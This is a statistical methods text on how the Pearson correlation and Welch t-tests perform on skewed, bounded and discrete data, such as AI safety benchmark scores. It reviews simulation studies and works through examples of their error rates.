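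Half the models have X² = 1, and the same half have Y² = 1, so E[X²] and E[Y²] are both 1/2. X²Y² is also 1 for that half, so E[X²Y²] is 1/2. The ratio is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, and the test rejects about 16.6% of the time in large samples.

This happens because the average models contribute nothing to the correlation but still count toward the test's sample size. With 200 models, r varies about as much as a correlation over 100 independent models would, but the test uses the cutoff for 200. Doubling the number of models doubles both numbers, so their ratio stays at 2. If only 10% of models were away from the centre, the ratio would be 10 and the long-run error rate would be 54%.

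These errors can also get the direction of a correlation wrong. In the example with a ratio of 2, the test reports a negative correlation 8.3% of the time. DiCiccio and Romano point out that this rate hardly changes if the true correlation is slightly positive. A researcher would then have about an 8% chance of concluding that more capable models are less safe when they are slightly safer.

Reshuffling the pairings gives a permutation test that is exact under independence, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains that reshuffling removes the dependence between the variables, so the reshuffled correlations have a ratio of 1 whatever the ratio in the original data. A studentized version of the test, which divides r by an estimate of τ, corrects this in large samples.

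Converting scores to ranks does not solve the problem in general either. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (Yu and Hutson, 2020) shows that the usual tests of Spearman's correlation have the same weakness, because ranks can also be uncorrelated but dependent. In the example above, the values −1, 0 and +1 become three equally spaced average ranks, so the ratio is still 2.

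Other patterns make the test conservative, so it produces few false alarms but can miss real correlations. Suppose half the models have average safety and a capability of ±1, while the other half have average capability and a safety of ±1. No model is unusual on both axes, so every product XY is zero, the ratio is zero, and the test almost never rejects. In a milder case, the models are spread evenly around a circle in a plot of safety against capability. The ratio is then 1/2 and the error rate is 0.6%.

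### What a safety ceiling does

A ceiling on safety scores does not by itself distort the Pearson test's error rate when there are many models. If half of all models score 100% regardless of capability, safety and capability can still be independent, and the error rate then approaches 5% as the number of models grows.

The Pearson test's error rate can be wrong when the spread of safety scores changes with capability, as it would if strong models all scored close to the limit while weak models varied widely. The test is equivalent to the usual regression test of a zero slope, which assumes the same spread at every level of capability.

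To isolate this effect, suppose average safety is the same at every level of capability but its variance is σ²(1 + bx), where x is capability in standard deviations from its mean. If b is negative, more capable models vary less. Writing γ for the skewness of capability, the ratio is

$$\tau^2 = E[x^2(1+bx)] = 1 + b\,\gamma$$

If capability is symmetric, γ is zero and the ratio is exactly 1, because the smaller variance among strong models offsets the larger variance among weak ones. These differences in variance don't cancel when capability is skewed.

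The simplest case has two groups with the same average safety. The weak models' safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the strong models' scores one of 0.1:

| Share of weak models | Share of strong models | Variance ratio | Long-run error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80% | 2.1 | 17.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.47 | 0.4% |

When capability has only two levels, the Pearson test is algebraically the same as Student's pooled t-test between the two groups. This explains the pattern in the table, since Student's test rejects too often when the smaller group has the larger variance. The Pearson test can therefore reject too often when a sample has many recent models near the ceiling and a few older models whose scores vary widely.

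The result for symmetric capability requires the variance to change linearly. If instead the standard deviation is proportional to 1 − 0.3x and capability is normal, the ratio is 1.17 and the error rate is 6.9%, which is still within Bradley's band.

The assumption of equal average safety is also restrictive. When strong models' scores crowd against a limit of 100%, their spread shrinks and their average usually rises. The correlation is then real, so rejecting the null hypothesis is not an error.

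### Averaging over prompts does not make models normal

A model's benchmark score is an average over many prompts, so the central limit theorem makes its measurement error approximately normal. This error is the gap between the model's score on these prompts and its average over all possible prompts. The theorem doesn't determine how true safety levels are distributed across models, so the scores may still not be normal.

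Suppose models pass about 80% of prompts on average and their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 500 prompts, the measurement error in a typical model's score is nearly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.018. This error accounts for 1.4% of the variance in scores across models. If the true pass rates are skewed, the scores keep about 98% of that skewness.

Adding prompts can move the scores further from normality, because it reduces the normally distributed measurement error that was hiding the shape of the underlying distribution. Averaging over prompts makes the scores roughly normal only when the models are about equally safe, so that measurement error produces most of the differences between them.

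### How one extreme model can dominate r

Suppose all but one of n models have a correlation of exactly zero. The last model is d standard deviations above the average of the others on both axes. The correlation over all n models is then

$$r = \frac{d^2}{n + d^2}$$

With 18 models and d = 4, r is 16/34 = 0.47, which is just significant at the 5% level. As d grows, r approaches 1, even though the other 17 models show no relationship.

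DiCiccio and Romano give a real example of this, using the numbers of sheep and cattle on 19 large Australian farms. The correlation is −0.46, and the Pearson test gives a p-value just below 0.05. One farm has 150 sheep and 707 cattle, nearly twice as many cattle as any other. Without it, the correlation is −0.26 and the p-value is about 0.3. The variance ratio estimated from all 19 farms is 2.1, and that farm contributes 83% of the numerator. When DiCiccio and Romano allow for the ratio with a normal approximation, the p-value is 0.17.

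An unusual model may be valid data, and it may be the most interesting model in the sample. But if the result of a significance test depends on that model, the test provides little evidence about the others.

### Why Fisher z intervals depend on kurtosis

Researchers usually calculate a confidence interval for a correlation with Fisher's z-transformation. They convert r to z = ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n−3), and convert the two limits back. For r = 0.60 over 18 models, this gives an interval from 0.18 to 0.83.

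The method relies on the fact that, for normal data with true correlation ρ, the variance of √n·r is approximately (1−ρ²)². The transformation stretches the scale by 1/(1−ρ²), which cancels the dependence on ρ and leaves a variance of approximately 1. DiCiccio and Romano show that this cancellation fails in general for non-normal data.

Standardize X and Y to have mean 0 and variance 1. In large samples, the error r − ρ is then approximately the average over models of

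$$XY - \frac{\rho}{2}\left(X^2+Y^2\right)$$

The error in r includes terms in X² and Y² because r divides by estimated standard deviations. These terms vanish when ρ is zero. Otherwise, the error also depends on the variances of X² and Y². When X is standardized, the variance of X² is the kurtosis of X minus 1, and the same holds for Y.

The effect is easy to calculate if safety is a linear function of capability plus independent noise. Let K_X be the kurtosis of capability and K_E the kurtosis of the noise. The variance of √n·z is then approximately

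$$1 + \frac{\rho^2}{4}\left(K_X + K_E - 6\right)$$

Normal variables have a kurtosis of 3, so the second term is zero. If both variables are exponential, with a kurtosis of 9, and the true correlation is 0.7, the variance is 2.47. A nominal 95% interval then covers the true correlation only 79% of the time. If both are uniform, with a kurtosis of 1.8, and the true correlation is 0.8, coverage is nearly 99%. These are large-sample values, so adding models to the sample does not bring coverage back to 95%.

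The formula also helps explain why researchers have disagreed about how reliable correlation tests are on non-normal data. Hutson, who proposed a bootstrap test for correlations in 2019, writes that Egon Pearson had concluded early on that r keeps its usual distribution even when the data are very far from jointly normal, but that later work disproved this. Zimmerman, Zumbo and Williams (2003), in *Bias in Estimation and Hypothesis Testing of Correlation*, report that the t-test of zero correlation stays close to its nominal level for several non-normal distributions, while Fisher z tests of other correlations are "grossly distorted". In their simulations, variables with zero correlation were always independent, so the variance ratio was 1 and kurtosis had no effect on the variance of r in large samples. The simulations did not include uncorrelated but dependent data, on which the t-test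 fails.

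## Simulation studies of the Welch test on skewed and discrete data

Psychologists and statisticians have simulated t-tests on non-normal data for decades, mostly for use with school and psychological test scores. Some report error rates within half a percentage point of the nominal 5%, while others report rates of 15% or more. The results differ mostly because the studies differ in whether the two groups have the same size and distribution, and in how skewed that distribution is.

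Several of these studies simulated only Student's test. Their results also apply to the Welch test when the groups are equal in size, because the two t statistics are then identical and Welch's degrees of freedom are never higher than Student's. With 25 observations per group, Student's cutoff is 2.01 and Welch's lies between 2.01 and 2.06. The Welch test therefore can't reject more often than Student's test, and it usually rejects almost as often. When the groups differ in size, the two tests can behave very differently.

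### Real test scores in equal groups

Real test scores are rarely normally distributed. Mends-Cole (2007), in *Probability Coverage and Interval Length for Welch's and Yuen's Techniques*, reports that Micceri surveyed 440 data sets in 1989 and found that all of them differed from a normal distribution at the 1% significance level. Sawilowsky and Blair (1992) then simulated Student's test on real score distributions of the kinds Micceri had identified. They found it robust if the test was two-sided and the groups were about equal in size, with at least 25 observations each. On moderately skewed scores (skewness between 1.25 and 1.75), the test tended to reject slightly too rarely.

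Moses and Klockars (2010), in *The Influence of Data Generation on Simulation Study Results*, studied discrete scores with a fixed minimum and maximum. They drew two samples of 30 from the same population, ran Student's test, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of nine populations. Seven of the populations were discrete and bounded, with features like a lump of scores at zero, two peaks, or scores that never occur. The error rate was between 4.5% and 4.9% on these seven, 4.2% on a skewed continuous distribution, and 4.5% on a normal one. Student's test is exact for normal data, so the gap between 4.5% and the nominal 5% is simulation noise, and differences of half a percentage point between the other populations don't mean much either.

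These results are also reassuring for the Welch test, given the argument about equal groups. But they come from the most favourable design possible, with equal group sizes and identical distributions.

The populations were also only moderately skewed. Moses and Klockars argue that simulations with extreme skewness, such as a value of 120, have little bearing on bounded scores, which can't be that skewed. This is true of the school tests they had in mind, but a pass-or-fail score reaches a skewness of 120 when a model fails about one prompt in 14,400. Their most skewed discrete population had a skewness of −1.97, and pass-or-fail scores are more skewed than that when a model fails less than about 15% of prompts.

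Bittmann (2025), in *Same or different?*, is more pessimistic despite using even milder data, and warns that every method compared covers the true difference too rarely when data are skewed. Bittmann simulated 75,000 pairs of groups, each with 15 to 200 observations, from beta distributions, which lie between 0 and 1. The parameters imply a skewness between about 0.1 and 1.1. The shortfall in coverage was tiny. Welch's 95% interval covered the true difference 94.7% of the time and Student's 94.8%, which correspond to error rates of 5.3% and 5.2%.

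Bittmann's most worrying figure is a Welch coverage of 93.5% among the pairs whose skewness differed most. The two groups in each pair apparently came from the same distribution, since a test of equal variances rejected in only 5.3% of pairs. If so, their skewness differed only by chance. Sorting the pairs by these chance differences puts more of the intervals that miss the true difference into some categories and fewer into others (where coverage was 95.5%), so 93.5% isn't the coverage that any particular kind of score would produce.

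### Why many researchers use Welch by default

The argument for the Welch test concerns unequal variances. Delacre and colleagues maintain that psychological groups seldom have equal variances, and that the Welch test loses little compared with Student's t-test when they do. Lakens (2015) explains that checking the variances first doesn't help because Levene's test, the usual check, often fails to detect a real difference.

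Zimmerman and Zumbo (2009), in *Hazards in Choosing Between Pooled and Separate-Variances t Tests*, show that the choice of test can greatly change the error rate when the groups differ in size as well as variance. They drew normal samples of 10 and 60 with equal means, 50,000 times per setting. When the smaller group had 1.8 times the standard deviation of the larger one, Student's test rejected almost 19% of the time and the Welch test about 5%. They also simulated a researcher who runs both tests and reports whichever is significant. This raised the error rate to about 8% even when the smaller group's standard deviation was only 1.1 times the larger group's.

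Those data were normally distributed. Mends-Cole repeated the comparison on seven of the real score distributions that Sawilowsky and Blair had used, with groups of 13 or 39 and a million repetitions per setting. On the five that are roughly symmetric, Welch's interval covered the true difference in 94.6% to 96.2% of repetitions across all the group sizes and standard deviations tested, while Student's coverage fell as low as 76.5%.

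The two skewed distributions show both sides of the debate. These are the error rates for one of them, a set of achievement scores with a skewness of −1.33:

| Group sizes | Standard deviations | Student | Welch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39 and 39 | equal | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 13 and 39 | equal | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| 13 and 13 | one four times the other | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| 13 and 39 | four times as large in the larger group | 0.8% | 5.5% |
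| 13 and 39 | four times as large in the smaller group | 24.7% | 8.2% |

When only the group sizes differ, Student's test does better than the Welch test. When the standard deviations differ as well, Student's test is either far too liberal or so conservative that it would miss many real differences. The Welch test always stays fairly close to the nominal error rate, but its highest error rate, 8.2%, is outside Bradley's band of 2.5% to 7.5%. On this evidence, using the Welch test by default makes sense for someone who knows nothing about the variances and whose data are no more skewed than the simulated data.

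### Unequal spread in equal groups

Textbooks often say that equal group sizes protect a t-test against unequal variances. Zimmerman (2004), in *Inflation of Type I Error Rates by Unequal Variances*, shows that this fails for skewed data. The study covered 25 distributions, with 50,000 repetitions per setting. Zimmerman drew two equal samples from one distribution, rescaled both so that the population mean was 0, and multiplied one sample by a constant to increase its spread. The null hypothesis of equal means therefore stayed true. With 25 observations per group, Student's test had these error rates:

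| Distribution | Equal spread | One group twice as spread out | Three times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Ceiling half a standard deviation above the mean | 5.0% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Exponential | 4.6% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| Lognormal | 3.9% | 7.4% | 10.0% |
| Weibull, shape 0.5 | 3.5% | 9.4% | 12.6% |

The last two distributions have skewnesses of 6.2 and 6.6, a little below the 6.9 of pass-or-fail scores with a 2% failure rate. When the two samples have equal spread, the test's error rates on these distributions are too low because the skewness of the samples cancels. It no longer fully cancels when one sample is stretched.

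This inflation shrinks as the samples grow, although Zimmerman writes that it doesn't depend on sample size. In Zimmerman's results for the Weibull distribution with one group twice as spread out, the error rate falls from 9.7% with 20 observations per group to 7.6% with 50 and 6.9% with 80. This decline matches the theory and suggests that a few hundred prompts per model would bring the error rate for such scores close to 5%.

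Because the groups were equal, all these rates are upper limits for the Welch test. Direct evidence suggests a similar error rate. *Robustness of statistical methods*, a paper on ceiling and floor effects, cites an earlier study in which the Welch test's error rate reached 8.3% on two lognormal distributions with unequal variances. The Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks instead of means, reached 49.1% on the same data.

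Zimmerman found the same weakness in the Wilcoxon test, even when the two groups' spreads were almost equal. On the scores with a ceiling half a standard deviation above the mean, making one group 10% more spread out gave the Wilcoxon test an error rate of 44% with 200 observations per group, while Student's test stayed at 5.0%. This happened because Zimmerman made the spreads unequal by multiplying one sample by 1.1, which also moved its ceiling scores slightly above the other sample's. About 31% of normal scores lie above that ceiling and are therefore set to it, and the Wilcoxon test ranks all of these scores in the multiplied sample above all of those in the other.

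This can't happen on a benchmark, where a perfect score is 1 for every model and two perfect scores are tied. So the 44% is weak evidence about safety scores. The mild t-test results on these scores have the same limitation.

### Unequal groups with the same distribution

The Welch test can reject too often when one group is very small, even if the data are normal and the variances are equal. Adusah and Brooks (2011), in *Type I Error Inflation of the Separate-Variances Welch t test*, simulated 3,738 combinations of group sizes 100,000 times each, with 3 to 30 observations in the smaller group and up to 150 in the larger. The Welch test's error rates ranged from 4.2% to 7.9%, and Student's from 4.5% to 5.6%. The highest Welch rates came from groups of three. With 5 observations against 25, the Welch test rejected 5.9% of the time and Student's test 4.9%. Once the smaller group had more than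 10 observations, the average rates of the two tests differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

This matters little for whole benchmarks, which have dozens or hundreds of prompts, but it could when a researcher splits a benchmark by type of harm and compares a type with five prompts to the rest.

Unequal group sizes are a much bigger problem when scores are skewed. Mends-Cole's summary of earlier work includes a simulation by Algina, Oshima and Lin (1994) with groups of 33 and 67, equal standard deviations and a skewness of 6.1, which is the skewness of pass-or-fail scores at a failure rate of 2.5%. Welch's coverage was 94%, so its total error rate was a tolerable 6%. But κ, the skewness of the difference between the two sample means, is 0.44 here. At that value, the approximation from the theory of the Welch test gives error rates of about 6% in one tail and 0% in the other, so nearly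 all the false alarms should favour the same group.

A more severe case comes from *Beyond the Sharp Null* (2017), a paper on randomized experiments. Its appendix gives code for a simulation with a strongly skewed beta outcome, groups of unequal size, and a treatment that has no effect. The Welch test rejects in 17% of the runs, with samples that the paper describes as moderate in size. This result is particularly relevant to graded safety scores because the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and the null hypothesis is true in the strictest sense, that both groups have the same distribution.

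Curtis (2024) used the Welch test to check whether people with psoriasis carry more rare variants of particular genes than people without it. The test gave poor results, so Curtis simulated Poisson counts, which describe how often a rare event happens, in groups of unequal size. The Welch test was liberal and systematically biased, and tended to produce extremely low p-values. Student's test did much better, and a test based on logistic regression did better still.

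An invented example shows how low a false positive's p-value can get. Two groups, one of 50 people and one of 10,000, have the same true average count of 0.02. When the small group has no events (37% of the time) and the large group's sample average is close to 0.02, Welch's t is about 14, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰, while Student's t is about 1. A researcher is unlikely to suspect that a result with such a small p-value is a false positive, and correcting for the number of tests wouldn't remove it.

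R runs the Welch test unless the user asks for Student's. *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's* (Curtis, 2024), a message to an R mailing list, suggested that users generally switch to Student's. Zimmerman and Zumbo's 19% error rate shows the danger of doing so if the variances differ. Curtis's advice suits counts of rare events, where groups with equal means also have equal variances, but it is risky as a general rule.

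### Is it plausible for means to be equal when variances are not?

De Winter (2025), in *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test*, agrees with Curtis that the Welch test is liberal when the data are skewed and the groups differ in size. The paper reports the same pattern in real data on gender differences in two psychological scales. It also confirms that Welch works well on normal data with unequal variances, but questions whether that situation matters, arguing that a null hypothesis of equal means with unequal variances is "often implausible to begin with". De Winter observes that, in practice, groups that differ in mean tend to differ in variance and skewness too.

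If that is right, the simulations in which Student's test performed poorly used conditions that rarely occur. A researcher would then lose little by using Student's test and would avoid the Welch test's problems with skewed data.

In some familiar kinds of data, the variance changes with the mean. The guide *Analyzing lognormal data* points out that the standard deviation of lognormal data depends on both the typical size of the values and their relative spread. If two groups have the same relative spread, the group with larger values therefore has the larger standard deviation.

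De Winter's argument always holds for pass-or-fail safety scores, since equal failure rates imply equal variances.

The case for Student's test over the Welch test is much weaker for graded scores. Suppose models A and B both have a mean score of 0.5. A earns partial credit on nearly every task, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while B scores 1 on half its tasks and 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If A has 500 scores and B has 50, Student's test rejects the true null hypothesis nearly half the time, because it pools the two variances with most of the weight on A's and so underestimates the uncertainty in B's mean. The Welch test rejects about 5% of the time. Graded scores can therefore make Student's test fail at least as badly as the Welch test fails on rare pass-or-fail outcomes.

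An error rate matters even when two means are close but not exactly equal. If B's true mean were very slightly higher than A's, Student's test would still show it as significantly *lower* almost a quarter of the time. That mistake is just as harmful if, as De Winter could reply, two models so different would never have exactly the same mean. Exact equality is unlikely for any two models, whatever their variances.

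De Winter's preferred alternative is to compare whole distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Anderson–Darling test. Such a test would correctly detect that A and B score differently, but it wouldn't show which is safer on average, which is what many safety comparisons are meant to find out.

### When several violations occur together

*Robust tests should be the default, not the backup* (Höfler, 2026) repeats the common criticism that studies finding t-tests robust violate one assumption at a time, while real data violate several. In the paper's example, each group has 30 observations from the same skewed distribution, plus outliers that appear with probability 5% in one group and 15% in the other. The p-value is 0.012 with ordinary regression, which is equivalent to Student's test here, and 0.307 with robust regression, which gives extreme values less weight.

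This is a single simulated data set, so it doesn't estimate an error rate. The outliers add 5 on average, which raises one population mean by 0.25 and the other by 0.75. The means therefore differ by 0.5, and rejecting their equality is not a false positive. The Welch test also correctly rejects equality, with p ≈ 0.013 calculated from the reported means and standard deviations. Giving less weight to extreme values may be the wrong choice for safety scores, since the researcher may most want to count a model's rare, severe failures.

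The general criticism is sound, though, and the older simulations in Mends-Cole's summary support it. Algina and colleagues found that the Welch test had an error rate of 6% when both groups had the same standard deviation. The rate rose to 10% when the smaller group's standard deviation was twice the larger group's, and to 12% when it was three times the larger group's. Luh and Guo (2000) used groups of 12 and 24 and a skewness of 6.2, with one standard deviation four times the other. The error rate was 9% when the larger group had the larger standard deviation and 15% when the smaller group did.

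Skewness makes the other factors a problem for the Welch test. On Mends-Cole's smooth symmetric distribution, groups of 13 and 39 with a fourfold difference in standard deviation gave an error rate of about 5%, whichever group was more variable.

### Which designs resemble safety scores

Pass-or-fail scores on the same number of prompts resemble the design that Moses and Klockars used, with groups of equal size and identical distributions under the null hypothesis. Their reassuring results should hold for failure rates of about 15% or more. At lower rates the Welch test becomes conservative instead of liberal, as in the theoretical example of two models that each have a 2% failure rate on 50 prompts. Requiring 25 observations per group guarantees little at that rate, because 25 prompts produce only half a failure on average.

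When the numbers of prompts differ, Curtis's Poisson counts are the best match for benchmark scores, since rare failures behave almost exactly like Poisson counts. The case for Student's test is strongest in this situation, which might arise when a researcher compares a model's failure rates on a large and a small category of prompts, or when one model answered only part of a benchmark.

Ratings from 1 to 5 cause less concern if they cluster at both ends of the scale. One of Mends-Cole's distributions looks much like this, with two strong peaks, a mean of 2.97 and a standard deviation of 1.69. Welch's coverage on it never fell below 94.9%, even with a group of 13.

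Graded harm scores are the hardest to match to these simulations. Zimmerman, Mends-Cole and the older studies made the variances unequal by stretching one distribution, so both groups kept the same skewness. On a benchmark, two models' score distributions can also differ in shape, like those of the steady model and the all-or-nothing model in the theory of the Welch test. The test's 36% error rate for that pair is more than twice its highest rate in any of these simulations.

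*Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), a study from search engine evaluation, found that discreteness hardly affects the t-test's error rate, while strong asymmetry distorts it in smaller samples. With 500 or more observations, the error rate was back at 5% even for the most asymmetric data simulated. This gives a rough idea of how many prompts are enough, though very rare failures require more.

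## Simulation studies of the Pearson test on non-normal data

Published simulations of the Pearson test reach different conclusions, mostly because the researchers generated their data differently. Some researchers find that the test's error rate stays near 5% on very different distributions, while others warn that non-normal data inflate it. One comparison found 95% intervals that covered the true correlation only 68% of the time. The results depend on whether the true correlation was zero and, if it was, whether the two variables were also independent.

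### Error rates when the variables are independent

Zimmerman and colleagues drew at least 20,000 samples per setting from a normal distribution and four non-normal ones. The two variables were independent, so every rejection was a false alarm:

| Distribution of both variables | 5% test, n = 10 | 5% test, n = 40 | 1% test, n = 10 | 1% test, n = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 4.9% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
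| Normal and uniform combined | 5.2% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Normal and exponential combined | 5.0% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Normal with 2% outliers | 5.2% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Normal and lognormal combined | 6.0% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

At the 5% level the test rejects about as often as it should in every case. At the 1% level it rejects more than twice as often as it should on the lognormal data, and using 40 observations hardly helps. On the same data it rejects too rarely at the 10% level (8.2% with 40 observations). The good result at 5% is therefore partly luck: r has too many extreme values and too few moderately large ones, and these two errors roughly cancel at that level. A researcher who corrects for multiple comparisons by running five tests at 1% each would get about twice the intended number of false alarms on data like these.

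Edgell and Noon (1984), among others, found that heavy tails (high kurtosis) can inflate the error rate even when the distributions are symmetric. This inflation fades as the sample grows if the variables are independent and have finite variances.

*Testing the significance of a correlation with nonnormal data* (Bishara and Hittner, 2012) makes the broadest comparison of tests. Its two simulation studies cover 12 methods, including the Pearson test, Spearman's rank correlation, several transformations of the data, a permutation test and various bootstrap tests, which resample the observed data. Bishara and Hittner start from the view that non-normal data can inflate the Pearson test's error rate and reduce its power. At most sample sizes of 20 or more, transforming the data to a normal shape before calculating r gave the fewest false positives and false negatives, and the best transformation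 was a general one based on ranks. With 10 or fewer observations and extremely non-normal data, the permutation test often did better than the other methods.

The earlier example of ten models, nine of them tied on capability and nine on safety, shows why. When the same model stands out on both, r is 1 and the Pearson test rejects. A permutation test compares this r with those from all possible pairings of the scores. One pairing in ten gives an r of 1, so the p-value is 0.10 and the test does not reject. Transforming the data doesn't help, because each variable still has only two distinct values and r stays the same.

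### The rank-based normal transformation

The transformation replaces each score with the value one would expect at that rank in a normal sample. DelosReyes and Padilla (2021), in *Estimation of Correlation Confidence Intervals Via the Bootstrap*, give the usual version, known as the rankit formula:

$$z_i = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\text{rank}_i - 0.5}{n}\right)$$

A researcher applies it to capability and safety separately:

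1. Rank the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Subtract 0.5 from each rank and divide by n, which gives a number between 0 and 1.
3. Find the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the distribution below it.
4. Calculate r from the new values and test it as usual.

Here are the steps for the safety scores of five invented models:

| Capability | Safety | Safety rank | (Rank − 0.5)/5 | Transformed safety |
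| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.28 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.28 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| 70 | 0.97 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.52 |

The transformation keeps the order of the scores but not the distances between them, so the gap between 0.40 and 0.95 becomes 0.76, the same as the gap between 0.98 and 0.99.

The transformation can't separate tied scores. If three of the five models had scored 1.00, they would share the average rank of 4 and all become 0.52. A ceiling or floor in the original scores therefore remains after the transformation. Bishara and Hittner's good results with the transformation may not carry over to a benchmark on which half the models have a perfect score.

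### Intervals and tests for correlations other than zero

The most worrying results concern Fisher z intervals. In a 2017 study summarized by DelosReyes and Padilla, Bishara and Hittner compared 11 kinds of confidence interval. The simulation crossed 46 combinations of skewness and kurtosis with sample sizes from 10 to 160 and true correlations of 0 and 0.5. Either both variables had the same shape or one was normal. In total, there were 920 scenarios with 10,000 samples each.

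In the worst scenario, the 95% Fisher z interval covered the true correlation about 68% of the time. Coverage was poor when both variables were non-normal, and it fell further with more skewness or kurtosis. Larger samples reduced coverage when the true correlation was 0.5 but improved it when the true correlation was zero. When one variable was normal, the interval worked about as intended.

The results of Zimmerman and colleagues follow the same pattern. They used Fisher's transformation to test the hypothesis that the correlation is 0.50, when it was 0.50, on the same distributions as before. These are the error rates of the 5% test:

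| Distribution | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal and uniform combined | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Normal and exponential combined | 8.5% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Normal and lognormal combined | 19.2% | 22.4% | 25.1% |
| Normal with 2% outliers | 18.8% | 29.7% | 37.0% |

More data can make the test worse when a few values are outliers. With 2% outliers, most samples of 10 contain none and look normal, but most samples of 40 contain at least one. Fisher's formula still narrows the interval as the sample grows, as if the data were normal. Even larger samples don't remove the problem because, according to the theory of the Pearson test, the variance of r depends on kurtosis at every sample size when the true correlation isn't zero.

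Kurtosis also explains why two older studies reached results that DelosReyes and Padilla describe as conflicting. Zeller and Levine (1974) found Fisher z intervals robust on uniform, J-shaped, bimodal and mildly heavy-tailed data. Berry and Mielke (2000), who drew a million samples per setting, found coverage too low whenever the data were non-normal and the correlation was not zero, and lower still in larger samples. Their distributions included one similar to a t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance, whereas scores between 0 and 1 always have finite variance.

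DelosReyes and Padilla simulated data closer in shape to average safety scores. They drew 1,000 samples for each of 1,518 conditions, with 20 to 400 observations per sample and true correlations from 0 to 0.5. Two of their distributions imitate beta distributions that lean towards the top of the scale, with skewnesses of −0.69 and −0.85. With 20 observations, Fisher z coverage stayed within 92.5% to 97.5% for skewnesses up to about 1.4, but not above that. This suggests that a mild lean towards the ceiling does little harm. However, they generated their data from polynomials of normal variables, which match a beta distribution's skewness and kurtosis but have no hard limit and no repeated scores.

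Bootstrap intervals performed acceptably if one variable was normal, but when both were non-normal they needed more than 200 observations, far more than a study with 18 models has.

### Whether ranks protect against these errors

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that Fisher's method is inaccurate on non-normal data even with large samples or after conversion to ranks. With 40 observations, their rank-based test of a correlation of 0.50 rejected 41% of the time on the lognormal data and 46% on the data with outliers. In Bishara and Hittner's 2017 simulations, by contrast, a Spearman interval and the rank-based normal transformation both had accurate coverage in all 920 scenarios.

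Most of this conflict arises because the studies judge rank methods against different population correlations. In Zimmerman and colleagues' data, the Pearson correlation was 0.50 but the rank correlations averaged about 0.56 in both cases. A test of whether the rank correlation equals 0.50 should reject that hypothesis if the sample is large enough. Bishara and Hittner instead checked whether each Spearman interval covered the population's *Spearman* correlation. Rank methods can therefore be accurate about the rank correlation but misleading about the Pearson correlation.

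### Uncorrelated variables that are not independent

The theory predicts lasting errors when variables are uncorrelated but dependent, yet none of the error rates so far come from such data. Karch, Perez-Alonso and Bergsma (2024) simulated such data in *Beyond Pearson's Correlation* but did not count the rejections as errors.

One study compared the Pearson test with newer tests that can detect any kind of dependence, using samples of 10 to 150. When the variables were independent, the Pearson test rejected in 4% to 5% of 10,000 samples in every setting, including those with skewed and heavy-tailed data. This is limited evidence of robustness because one of the two variables, X, must have been normal throughout, which is enough to make the Pearson test exact under independence. X's normality follows from the study's description of its linear case with normal errors as bivariate normal.

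In another setting, the average of the second variable, Y, was the same at every value of X, so the correlation was zero, but the spread of Y grew with the distance of X from zero. Karch and colleagues counted rejections in this setting as power rather than as errors because the variables are dependent. If X is normal with a mean of zero, the variance ratio from the theory is 3, and the Pearson test rejects about 26% of the time in large samples. These rejections are correct as evidence of dependence, but they would be false alarms in a test of whether safety rises with capability.

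*Inferences About the Skipped Correlation Coefficient* also states that when the Pearson test rejects, it is reasonable to conclude that the variables are dependent, but that the test is unsatisfactory for judging how strong the association is.

The newer tests are designed for this broader question. The distance correlation test compares the joint distribution of two variables with the one they would have if they were independent, and computes its p-value by reshuffling the data. In Karch and colleagues' simulations, its power was never more than 7 percentage points below the Pearson test's, and for some curved relationships it was up to 93 points higher. They also applied both tests to data from 80 people aged 4 to 25, in which the ability to tell emotions apart falls in adolescence and then rises again. The Pearson test gave a p-value of 0.115 and the distance correlation test gave 0.041.

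A similar U-shape between capability and safety would be worth knowing about. But a significant distance correlation doesn't show whether safety rises or falls with capability, so it can't support the claim that more capable models are safer.

### What the designs leave out

The studies differ in how they produced a zero correlation, and few used scores like those on a benchmark:

| Study | Zero correlation | Bounded, discrete or piled-up scores |
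| --- | --- | --- |
| Zimmerman and colleagues | Independent variables | None |
| DelosReyes and Padilla | Independent variables | Smooth imitations of bounded distributions |
| Karch and colleagues | Independent variables; dependent ones counted towards power | One distribution with a lower limit, but no pile-up |

*Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for 11 Robust Correlations in the Presence of Outliers* (Li, 2022) compared Pearson's r with 11 alternatives that limit the influence of extreme values. Three of them, based on medians or on trimming, did consistently better than r when there were outliers. The true correlation was always between 0.10 and 0.80, so the simulation did not measure how often a test of zero correlation rejects a true null hypothesis. Li made the outliers by multiplying 5% to 20% of the scores by 5 or 10. Safety scores can't contain outliers that large. If their standard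 deviation is 0.15, for instance, the whole scale from 0 to 1 is less than seven standard deviations long.

*Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (de Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2016) examines how much each coefficient varies from sample to sample. Spearman's coefficient had an 18% larger standard deviation than Pearson's on normal data with a correlation of 0.8. On exponential data with a correlation of 0.4, Pearson's was 14% more variable with 18 observations and 27% more variable with 1,000.

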